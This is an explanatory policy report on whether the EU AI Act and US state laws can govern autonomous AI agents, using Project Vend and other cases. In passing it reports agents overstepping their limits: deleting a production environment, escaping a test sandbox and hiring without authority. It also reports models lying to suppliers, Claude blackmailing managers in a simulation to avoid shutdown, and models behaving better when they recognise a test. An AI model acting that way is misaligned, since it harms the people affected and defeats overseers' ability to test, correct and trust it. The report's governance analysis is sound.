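# Can existing AI governance handle autonomous AI systems?

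## What autonomous AI systems do and what the rules assumed

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and company practices meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of it was developed for systems that produce an output, such as a score, a forecast or a paragraph of text, for a person to read and act on. An AI agent takes those actions itself. Somebody gives it a goal, and it plans the work, uses other software and carries out a long series of steps with limited human involvement. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and process invoices, and one firm has agents running a shop and a café.

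Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether existing rules can handle autonomous AI systems. They disagree about every main instrument of AI law: the tests for which systems a law covers, checks before release, human oversight, monitoring, liability, and enforcement.

### What makes a system an agent

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains no definition of an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this a deliberate choice: the legislature wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their design, so that it would not have to amend the definition each time the engineering changed. They characterise agents by five functional features instead. An agent that handles a company's invoices, one of the uses they list, has all five:

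1. It plans. Told to clear the month's invoices, it works out that it must read each one, match it to a purchase order and then arrange payment.
2. It uses tools, meaning other software: databases, web browsers, banking interfaces. Nannini and colleagues treat this as the critical difference from a language model on its own.
3. It carries out the intermediate steps without a person approving each one. This is a matter of degree. Some agents ask for confirmation before every action and others run from start to finish alone.
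4. It changes things outside itself. The email goes out, the database entry changes, the money moves.
5. It adjusts to feedback. If a payment fails, it may retry, try another route or pass the case to a human.

A credit-scoring model has none of these features. It takes in an applicant's income and debts and returns a score, and the lender decides how to use it. Before release, the developer can test the model on old loans, where the bank knows who repaid, and count the errors. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts such models with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. That agent has to balance efficiency, equity and local policy, and no single allocation is unambiguously correct, so its developer has no set of correct answers to test it against.

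Chatbots are more similar to agents, since most current agents are built on a language model. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots". A chatbot can give bad advice about a flight, while Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, could book the flight by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser much as a person would. Giving a chatbot an email account and a payment card makes it nearly an agent, without any change to the underlying model.

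Mistakes by autonomous AI systems can have direct effects. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service, according to *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

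### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which staff called Claudius, was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices and chat with customers on Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, the AI testing firm that partnered on the trial, whose staff restocked the shelves and, unknown to the agent, acted as the wholesaler. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit into the amount of text the model could process at once.

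The shop lost money, though Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods when a customer asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It bought tungsten cubes because of a staff joke and sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense because nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At one point it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

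Anthropic and Andon Labs then rebuilt the set-up and reported the results in the second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) ran the shop with better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the chief executive contributed little to this improvement. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more.

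Claudius remained easy to mislead. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire and the pay, $10 an hour, was below California's minimum wage. At the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters set out to break the system, it gave away a PlayStation 5. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss there at over $1,000, though the newspaper's headline put it in the hundreds.

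None of this was a controlled experiment. Many of the customers were Anthropic staff who enjoyed fooling the agent, the company kept changing the set-up, and the models are now well out of date. Later evidence is more relevant to current agents, and it points to a different kind of failure. In a simulated version of the task, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave each model $500 and a year to make money. GPT-6 Sol ended with an average of $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. All three models also lied to suppliers, which a test that measured only profit would reward. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its old distributor's price list. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed deliberate invention,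 so the lies it counted were not slips of memory.

Real premises are messier than simulations. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doubted humans could do much better than an agent with a vending machine. Yet when about 25 journalists sent orders to one of the firm's agents at once, it lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made and then ordered everything the night before the event. At the firm's San Francisco shop, the agent in charge dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, having forgotten the policy that it had written itself, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported. And when the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong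 (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### The laws and their dates

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared and nearly four years before Operator. The Act borrows its method from EU product safety law. It bans a few uses and sorts other systems by risk, largely according to their intended purpose, meaning the use stated by the provider (the company that puts the system on the market). High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before they are sold or used. Providers mostly carry out this check against the Act's requirements themselves. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. A voluntary code of practice explains how the makers of the most capable models can meet those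 duties.

| Regime | What it does | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sets duties for AI systems by risk, and for general-purpose AI models | Proposed April 2021; in force August 2024; high-risk duties postponed in June 2026 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Gives model providers a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Published July 2025 |
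| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Makes producers liable for defective products, software included, without proof of carelessness | In force December 2024; covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
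| Illinois SB 315 | Imposes similar duties and adds independent audits | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, in large part because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The rules will now apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, claims about how these rules handle agents are based on the text, because there is no enforcement record.

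The American state laws are newer, and their drafters had seen AI agents. The fintech news site The Paypers gives the timetable for all three in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first in any state. All three laws regulate large developers rather than particular uses of a system, so criticism of the EU's design does not automatically apply to them.

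### Three assumptions in the EU AI Act

Gardhouse and colleagues find three tacit assumptions in the Act, all workable for a credit-scoring model and all shaky for an agent.

One assumption is that a provider can assess a system on its own when releasing it. But an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools it can reach, the permissions it holds, and the people it deals with. Anthropic never gave its AI shopkeeper, Claudius, a payment interface, so that it would have to check with a human before buying anything. With a company credit card, the same model with the same instructions would have been more dangerous, because it could have made purchases without that check.

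The Act's design also depends on risk staying fairly stable after release. Claudius accumulated notes and customers. Within months its operators had replaced the model, added a browser and a customer database, put another agent in charge of it and opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic found no clear division between the first phase and the second. An assessor who had examined the shop in April would have known rather little about how it operated by December.

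Finally, the Act assigns duties by role, chiefly to the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer, who uses that system under its own authority. In Project Vend, Anthropic made the model and hosted the shop, Andon Labs built much of the system around it and supplied the labour, and a newspaper later controlled the shop for a while. One could fit these parties into the Act's categories, but the party best placed to foresee a problem would not always have the duty to prevent it.

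The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and allows for adaptiveness after deployment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risk continuously, and the code of practice requires tests of how a model behaves when connected to tools. The drafters therefore did foresee change. A narrower criticism still applies, because the heaviest duties depend on a classification and documents that a provider mostly settles before the system reaches its users.

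Experts disagree about how much this matters. Nannini and colleagues hold that existing law already covers agents and needs interpretation, since an agent satisfies every element of the Act's definition and several other EU laws also apply. But they argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents but think its structure fits them badly, and they want regulators to have far more expertise and capacity. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure so that people can see what agents are doing and settle who is liable for it.

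These positions overlap more than the labels suggest. Kolt is a co-author of *Regulating AI Agents*, and the remedies that Gardhouse and Oueslati proposed in May 2026, technical standards and official guidance, are forms of interpretation. They still disagree about whether a company that builds an agent in good faith could do what the Act requires if it had a good enough standard to follow, or whether it would be unable to meet duties of this kind even then.

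## How a law decides which systems it covers

The EU AI Act and the American state laws impose obligations on a company only if it meets a test for coverage. Most of the EU's rules depend on how a provider intends its system to be used. The EU and the states also consider how much computation was used to train the underlying model, and the states consider the developer's revenue as well. An agent can do a great deal of real-world work without meeting any of these tests.

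### Intended use

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if product safety law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The second, which matters more for office software, covers certain uses in the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, these uses include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and making decisions on promotion and dismissal.

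Annex III does not list much of what agents do today. Nannini and colleagues classify a recruitment agent as high-risk outright, but an agent that answers customers or processes invoices as high-risk only if its work feeds into something like a credit decision. Coding agents do not appear in Annex III. Amazon's Kiro was able to cause a 13-hour outage because of the access it had, but access is not one of the criteria. Kiro would probably have been high-risk only if its provider had intended it as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

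Even for a listed use, classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before releasing it. This is easy enough for recruitment software that the provider describes as sorting job applicants, but the provider of a general agent may say only that it does office work. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status through its own description, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent.

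Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistent limits, particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The provider must describe any limits clearly and concretely in all its materials, and a disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if its advertising or examples promote the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

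Suppose a company buys a general office agent for email, documents and scheduling, and a manager asks it to rank 200 job applicants from their CVs. Ranking applicants is an Annex III use. The European Commission gives an automated ranking tool as an example, even where recruiters can override it. The remaining question is whether the provider intended this use.

| How the provider describes the agent | Status on release | Who carries the provider's duties for the ranking |
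|---|---|---|
| Handles any office task, with no consistent limits | High-risk | The agent's provider |
| Terms of service exclude recruitment, but advertisements show the agent shortlisting candidates | High-risk | The agent's provider |
| All materials clearly exclude recruitment and other high-risk uses | Not high-risk | Probably the employer, for changing the intended purpose |

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The agent could file the CVs in a searchable database or schedule the interviews and qualify for the exemption. Ranking candidates is too close to the decision to qualify, and a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Requiring a human to approve the ranking would not exempt the system, because its purpose stays the same. Splitting the job among several agents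 would not help either, because the Commission would assess them together, and the draft mentions agentic systems by name. If a job-seeker asked the same agent to rank vacancies, that use would fall outside the employment category, since only the job-seeker would see the result.

This answers the obvious evasions fairly well, but paragraph 12 does not require the agent to refuse the manager's request. It concerns what the provider writes and how it markets the product, so a careful provider could exclude recruitment in every document and still sell an agent that ranks applicants whenever somebody asks. The employer might then take on the duties of a provider because one manager typed one sentence, despite knowing little about how the agent was built or tested. It is unclear whether a single request is enough to change the intended purpose, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines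 on that part of the Act.

The manager in this example asked for a ranking, but an agent that plans its own work can arrive at a high-risk use without anyone asking for it. An agent told to cut a shop's costs, for instance, might start scoring the staff. The draft's test of foreseeable uses may cover this if the provider marketed the agent broadly. If the agent has a narrow stated purpose, the provider would have to classify it based on a plan that does not exist yet.

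Companies found the risk categories difficult to apply well before agents were common. In *AI Act* (2023), the German industry initiative appliedAI reviewed 106 AI systems used in ordinary corporate functions. It judged 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42, nearly 40%. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Much of the difficulty came from undefined terms, which left it unclear what counts as a "task" when software allocates tasks, or where a "safety component" begins.

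That study used drafts of the Act from 2021 and 2022, so its 40% figure does not measure the law now in force. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used the final text to classify 628 German AI start-ups. A language model did the first classification and lawyers reviewed it, leaving 69 start-ups, or 11%, unresolved. The drop from 40% overstates the improvement because the researchers classified each start-up by its riskiest use, so one clearly high-risk product settled a company's class even if its other products were unclear. They also finished before the Commission published its draft guidelines. They could not classify the remaining start-ups because public descriptions were incomplete or because the answer depended on how a customer would deploy the system. Better definitions would help little with the second problem, and a general agent's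 classification depends mostly on how the customer deploys it.

### Training computation

Developers can measure computation by counting floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common estimate for a language model's main training run is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's.

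| Trigger | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: over 10²⁵ operations | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53: over 10²⁶ operations | Any developer of such a "frontier model" | Publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
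| California SB 53: over 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue over $500 million | "Large frontier developer" | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework and summarise assessments of catastrophic risk |

A model above the EU's threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk. California's definition has no such exceptions.

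Both numbers stand in for capability, which is harder to measure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, which suggested that regulators would have more and more models to supervise. The higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, may have the opposite problem of covering too few. In December 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Many had used considerably fewer.

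California's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification of an earlier model. McCandlish's figure also includes these later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that links to his clarification. If that is right, most of the 2026 Claude models are probably not frontier models under California law.

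The counting rule could still bring some of these models under the law. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train one model and then 4 × 10²⁵ to turn it into a successor. Each stage is below the threshold, but on the natural reading of the statute the successor's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes it a frontier model. According to 机器之心, McCandlish was talking about the computation used in a single training run. The legal total for any Claude model that began as an earlier one could therefore be higher than the published figure.

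Anthropic as a company is probably still covered. A developer counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun training, even one model above the threshold, and one reply to the forum post guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. But most of California's duties apply to frontier models rather than to everything a frontier developer makes. For a Claude model below the threshold, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish the release report or report a critical incident, however capable the agents that people build on it. The EU's lower threshold would still cover any of these models that used more than 10²⁵ operations.

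Computation has also become a worse proxy for what a model can do. When legislators drafted the EU Act, the first training stage took 90–99% of all training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on later training, on synthetic data (text that another model has written) and on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Regulators often don't count this computation. The EU Act's preamble says to count synthetic data generation, but California's rule doesn't expressly mention it. A small model that learned from a very large one might therefore stay under California's threshold.

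A more basic difficulty with agents is that the count covers only the model's training, so a model with just a chat window has the same total as the same model with a browser and a company credit card. Some industry researchers are considering another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It would capture efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. As a way to identify capable agents, it would share some of the present thresholds' defects.

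### The developer's revenue

California's heaviest duties apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Legislators spared smaller developers because compliance costs are harder for them to bear. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a study for the European Commission that put the first-year cost of complying with the EU AI Act at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product from a 50-person company. A developer with $500 million in revenue could easily pay that, while a start-up might have to dismiss engineers.

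However, a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its agents can do. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and sell nothing for a year. In California it would have to produce only the short release reports and the incident reports, and would not have to publish a safety framework.

The gap is wider for companies that build agents on models they did not train, as most agent builders do. Andon Labs, for example, put an agent built on other companies' models in charge of a shop with staff. Such a firm would fall outside California's definition even if its revenue passed $500 million, because it has not trained a frontier model. The state laws put their duties on the model's developer, which may know nothing about the shop.

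The EU Act has no minimum size for high-risk duties. Small companies get simpler documentation, lower fees and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products under a regulator's supervision. A three-person firm that sells a recruitment agent still has to meet the main requirements. On this point the EU's design suits agents better, though some small firms will struggle to comply.

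### Release, internal use and testing

Product law usually starts to apply when a product reaches the market, and the EU AI Act follows that pattern. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or model in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. For systems, the Act adds a second starting point, "putting into service", which includes a company's first use of its own system for its intended purpose. An employer that builds a recruitment agent and uses it only in its own office can therefore be the provider of a high-risk system.

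According to the Act's preamble, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This boundary will be hard to draw for agents. If an unreleased model writes much of the code in a company's commercial software, it is arguably essential to that product, even though no customer ever deals with it.

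Some powerful models have not been released. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, and that the last scored well above the company's best public model. A developer can use such a model internally for months before selling it.

The EU Act exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions, which it defines as tests outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Anthropic's shop experiment, with real customers and real money, would have been a real-world test if the company had run it in Europe. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face are a harder case, because OpenAI meant the test to stay inside a closed environment. The definition fits tests that a developer chooses to run outside a closed environment, so a developer whose agent escapes from one may still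 be exempt.

The EU's voluntary code of practice narrows this gap for models that companies plan to market. Companies that sign it must assess risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, before release. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the assessment informs decisions about whether a company may continue developing a model. The preamble's exception may still apply to a model that the company never releases.

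California's SB 53 goes further, covering a developer once it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk, by default every three months. But the statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An internal agent that wipes a customer's database is unlikely to cause harm on that scale. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations also applies to internal models, so a model trained efficiently enough to stay below it may fall outside the law altogether.

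### The reply that every agent is already covered

Nannini and colleagues hold that every agent already fits the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which includes agents that ask for approval before each step and agents that never ask. It also covers systems whose outputs influence "physical or virtual environments", as an agent's actions do.

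They are right about the definition, but meeting it brings few duties on its own. The Act's bans apply, as do transparency rules such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems.

Their stronger argument is that other EU laws apply based on what an agent does, whatever its class under the AI Act. An agent that reads customers' orders handles personal data, so data protection law applies. If a coding agent's work goes into a connected product, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also apply. They therefore tell providers to start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data and systems it touches, and the people it affects.

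This is sensible advice, and it covers access, which the high-risk list leaves out. It works best when a provider can predict what the agent will do. The San Francisco shop agent dismissed someone, which anyone listing the actions of an agent that manages a shop's staff should have anticipated. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer, which an inventory is less likely to have included because Claudius had no authority to hire.

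## Checks before release and systems that change afterwards

An inventory of an agent's actions also gives its provider a starting point for the checks that a high-risk system must pass before release. Makers of toys and pressure vessels go through similar checks, in which they examine a product, document it and declare that it meets the legal requirements. That works because a product like a pressure vessel changes little in the months after it passes. Within three months, however, an agent may have gained new tools, accumulated stored notes and had its model replaced.

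### From risk assessment to release

Suppose a company builds an agent to allocate a city's housing assistance, the task that Gardhouse and colleagues use as an example. The agent reads applications, looks up incomes in a public register, ranks the households and writes to them with the result. Access to public benefits is one of the high-risk areas in Annex III, so the company must complete five steps:

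1. Risk management (Article 9). The company identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them. It must keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. For an agent, the work includes deciding which actions it may take alone and which need a person's confirmation.
2. Accuracy, robustness and consistency (Article 15). The company chooses its measures, tests the agent and states the accuracy levels in the instructions for use.
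3. Technical documentation. The company records the design, the test results and any later changes that it already plans.
4. Conformity assessment (Article 43). The company compares the agent, the documentation and its own quality management with the Act's requirements.
5. Release. The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark familiar from toys and electronics, and enters the agent in an EU database.

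The company does all of this itself, including assessing its own work. Nannini and colleagues expect the vast majority of Annex III systems to be assessed this way, because the Act requires an outside assessor only for the biometric systems among them. An outside body does assess AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The reasonable case for self-assessment is that the company knows the agent better than an inspector would, and that an authority can later demand the company's documents and even its source code. But the company chooses what to measure. That choice is fairly narrow for a credit-scoring model, because an authority can check the declared error rate against old loans, but much wider for the housing agent.

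Even the number of assessments can be a matter of judgement. If the housing agent hands work to three smaller agents, Nannini and colleagues think the product could count as one AI system or as four, depending on whether the company also sells the smaller agents separately.

### Accuracy without a correct answer

Suppose the city has 100 flats and 400 eligible households. One version of the agent favours the households that have waited longest, and another favours those in the worst conditions. Both policies are defensible, but the two lists might share only 40 households, so scoring one against the other would give an accuracy of 40%. The company could measure how often the agent agrees with past decisions by the city's caseworkers, but a high score would show only that the agent imitates them, including their prejudices.

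Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure for many agent tasks. They argue that consistency has the same problem, because testers usually measure it as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time. They are right about the allocation as a whole, but parts of the job have correct answers. For example, the company can test whether the agent reads the income on a payslip correctly.

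High scores on individual steps are still weak evidence that an agent can complete a whole task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time will complete all 20 without a mistake only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Its chance of success will be higher if it notices and fixes its mistakes, and may be lower if one mistake leads to others.

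The city could also supply the missing standard by ranking its priorities in a rule precise enough to check. Accuracy would then be easy to measure, but an ordinary program could apply such a rule, so the city would have less reason to buy an agent.

Robustness is more promising because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change. Article 15 requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people and other systems, which could cover failures that appear only when several systems interact. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins. Testing only one station's algorithm could easily have missed the collusion.

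The Act's examples of robustness, backups and fail-safe plans, are narrower. They help when a component breaks, but an agent can do serious harm while every component works. In a simulated company, Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to internal emails, which showed that managers planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. A backup would not have prevented this, because no component had failed.

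In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) criticise the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. They argue that conventional testing, which compares a fixed output with a known baseline, cannot reliably validate a system that works out its own path. This is too strong as a claim about testing in general, since Andon Labs caught models lying to suppliers in a year-long shop simulation. But nobody has settled how many such lies a company may find and still release the agent.

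Article 9 fills some of the gap because it requires providers to address foreseeable risks even when they have no metric for them. The duty covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harms from interactions nobody foresaw. Providers must keep reviewing risks, so an unforeseen harm in May should become a known risk by June, but this does not help the households already affected.

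### Testing models with tools and over long tasks

The housing company probably did not train the model its agent uses. If that model poses systemic risk, its maker has separate duties under Article 55 of the Act, including adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). The EU's Code of Practice on these duties suits agents better than Article 15 does.

Under the code, testers must examine how a model answers single questions and also try to bring out what it can do with tools and supporting software. The tests must also be open-ended enough to reveal abilities nobody was looking for. In an example from Gardhouse and colleagues, a model's developer gives an agent a long task, such as managing customer requests, and watches whether it starts to take unintended actions as conditions change.

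The company that made the model then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Independent evaluators play a key part in the assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. A high-risk agent can therefore be released without outside scrutiny even when independent evaluators have assessed the model it is built on.

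These tests would reveal little about the housing agent. They concern systemic risks, four of which every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Unfair allocation of flats in one city is too local to count as a systemic risk. The model's maker also doesn't know which registers the agent will search or what letters it may send.

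A model may also behave differently in any of the tests described so far because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. They were also better at spotting tests in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats. The long, tool-based tests that the code encourages may therefore be among the easiest for a model to recognise.

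Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In its blackmail experiment, Anthropic also asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in more than half of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in fewer than a tenth of those where it stated that it was in a test. This is a correlation within one artificial scenario, and what a model writes about its reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But the result is a bad sign for pre-release testing, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

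### When a change requires a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A change that the provider planned, tested and documented in advance does not count as substantial. American regulators similarly approve some changes to medical software in advance.

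The table applies this definition to the housing agent.

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The agent starts using a second income register, which the company tested and documented before release | No |
| The company connects the agent to the city's payment system, which the original assessment did not cover | Very likely |
| The agent keeps notes on past cases, within limits that the company tested | No |
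| The notes gradually change how the agent ranks households | Unclear |
| The company moves to a new version of the model under a plan it documented before release | Probably not, if the plan was specific enough |
| The company moves to a new version of the model without a plan | Yes, if the new version affects compliance |

**A new tool.** Nannini and colleagues treat choosing a tool from a documented list as normal operation. The payment system is different because it could send money to the wrong household, a kind of harm the company never assessed. It also increases the number of paths the agent's work can take. An agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* paths, so over eight steps, going from 10 tools to 11 raises the maximum from 100 million to about 214 million. Most of these paths would never occur, and testers of any complex software have to work from samples.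 But the company can't assume that its old sample still represents what the agent does.

Some agents find and connect to new tools while they run. The company's assessment may then describe an outdated set of tools, even though the company itself has changed nothing.

**Accumulated memory.** If the company retrained the model on each month's cases, the retraining might count as a substantial modification unless the original assessment had covered it. Stored notes are harder to classify. Suppose caseworkers overrule the agent several times for giving a large family a small flat. The agent records this, and by summer it is ranking large families lower. Nobody has altered the software, and the change did not happen on any particular day.

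The European Commission's guide to product law treats a software change as creating a new product if three conditions are met: the change alters the product's functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard changes or the risk increases, and somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service. This test works for a firmware update. It does not settle the housing agent's case, because the agent never goes through a second release and it is unclear whether it could ever meet the third condition. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch between checks before release and systems that change afterwards the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

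The new European standard on quality management lets a provider treat changes from learning as planned maintenance if it specifies the changes and the expected performance in advance. The company can limit how far its agent's rankings drift, but it can't predict how they will move within those limits. When Nannini and colleagues wrote, the Commission had not addressed whether such drift counts as "foreseen".

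Replacing an agent's model can affect every step of its work at once, and the operators of Anthropic's office shop replaced theirs within months. A company's plan for future changes can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. It can only list the tests that any replacement must pass, which a regulator might find too vague. Without a plan, the company has to repeat much of the original testing just to learn whether the new model affects compliance and the law therefore requires a new assessment. Some companies may respond by keeping an older, less reliable model, and others by writing a plan so broad that it covers almost anything.

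### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This conclusion depends on the burden of proof being on the provider, which must be able to show that its agent still behaves as it did when assessed. Language models vary from run to run, so the same application might get slightly different answers on Monday and Tuesday. A provider that cannot tell this ordinary variation from a lasting shift cannot show that the agent remains accurate and robust. It also cannot show that it meets the duties on logging, monitoring and human oversight.

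One proposal is to treat the agent's state as versioned software. The provider would save copies of the tool list, memory and permissions at set intervals, compare the agent's behaviour with measurements from the original assessment, and decide in advance how large a difference triggers a review. If an agent that ranks housing applications starts ranking large families lower in May, the company can restore April's memory, run the same applications many times and see whether the notes in the agent's memory caused the change.

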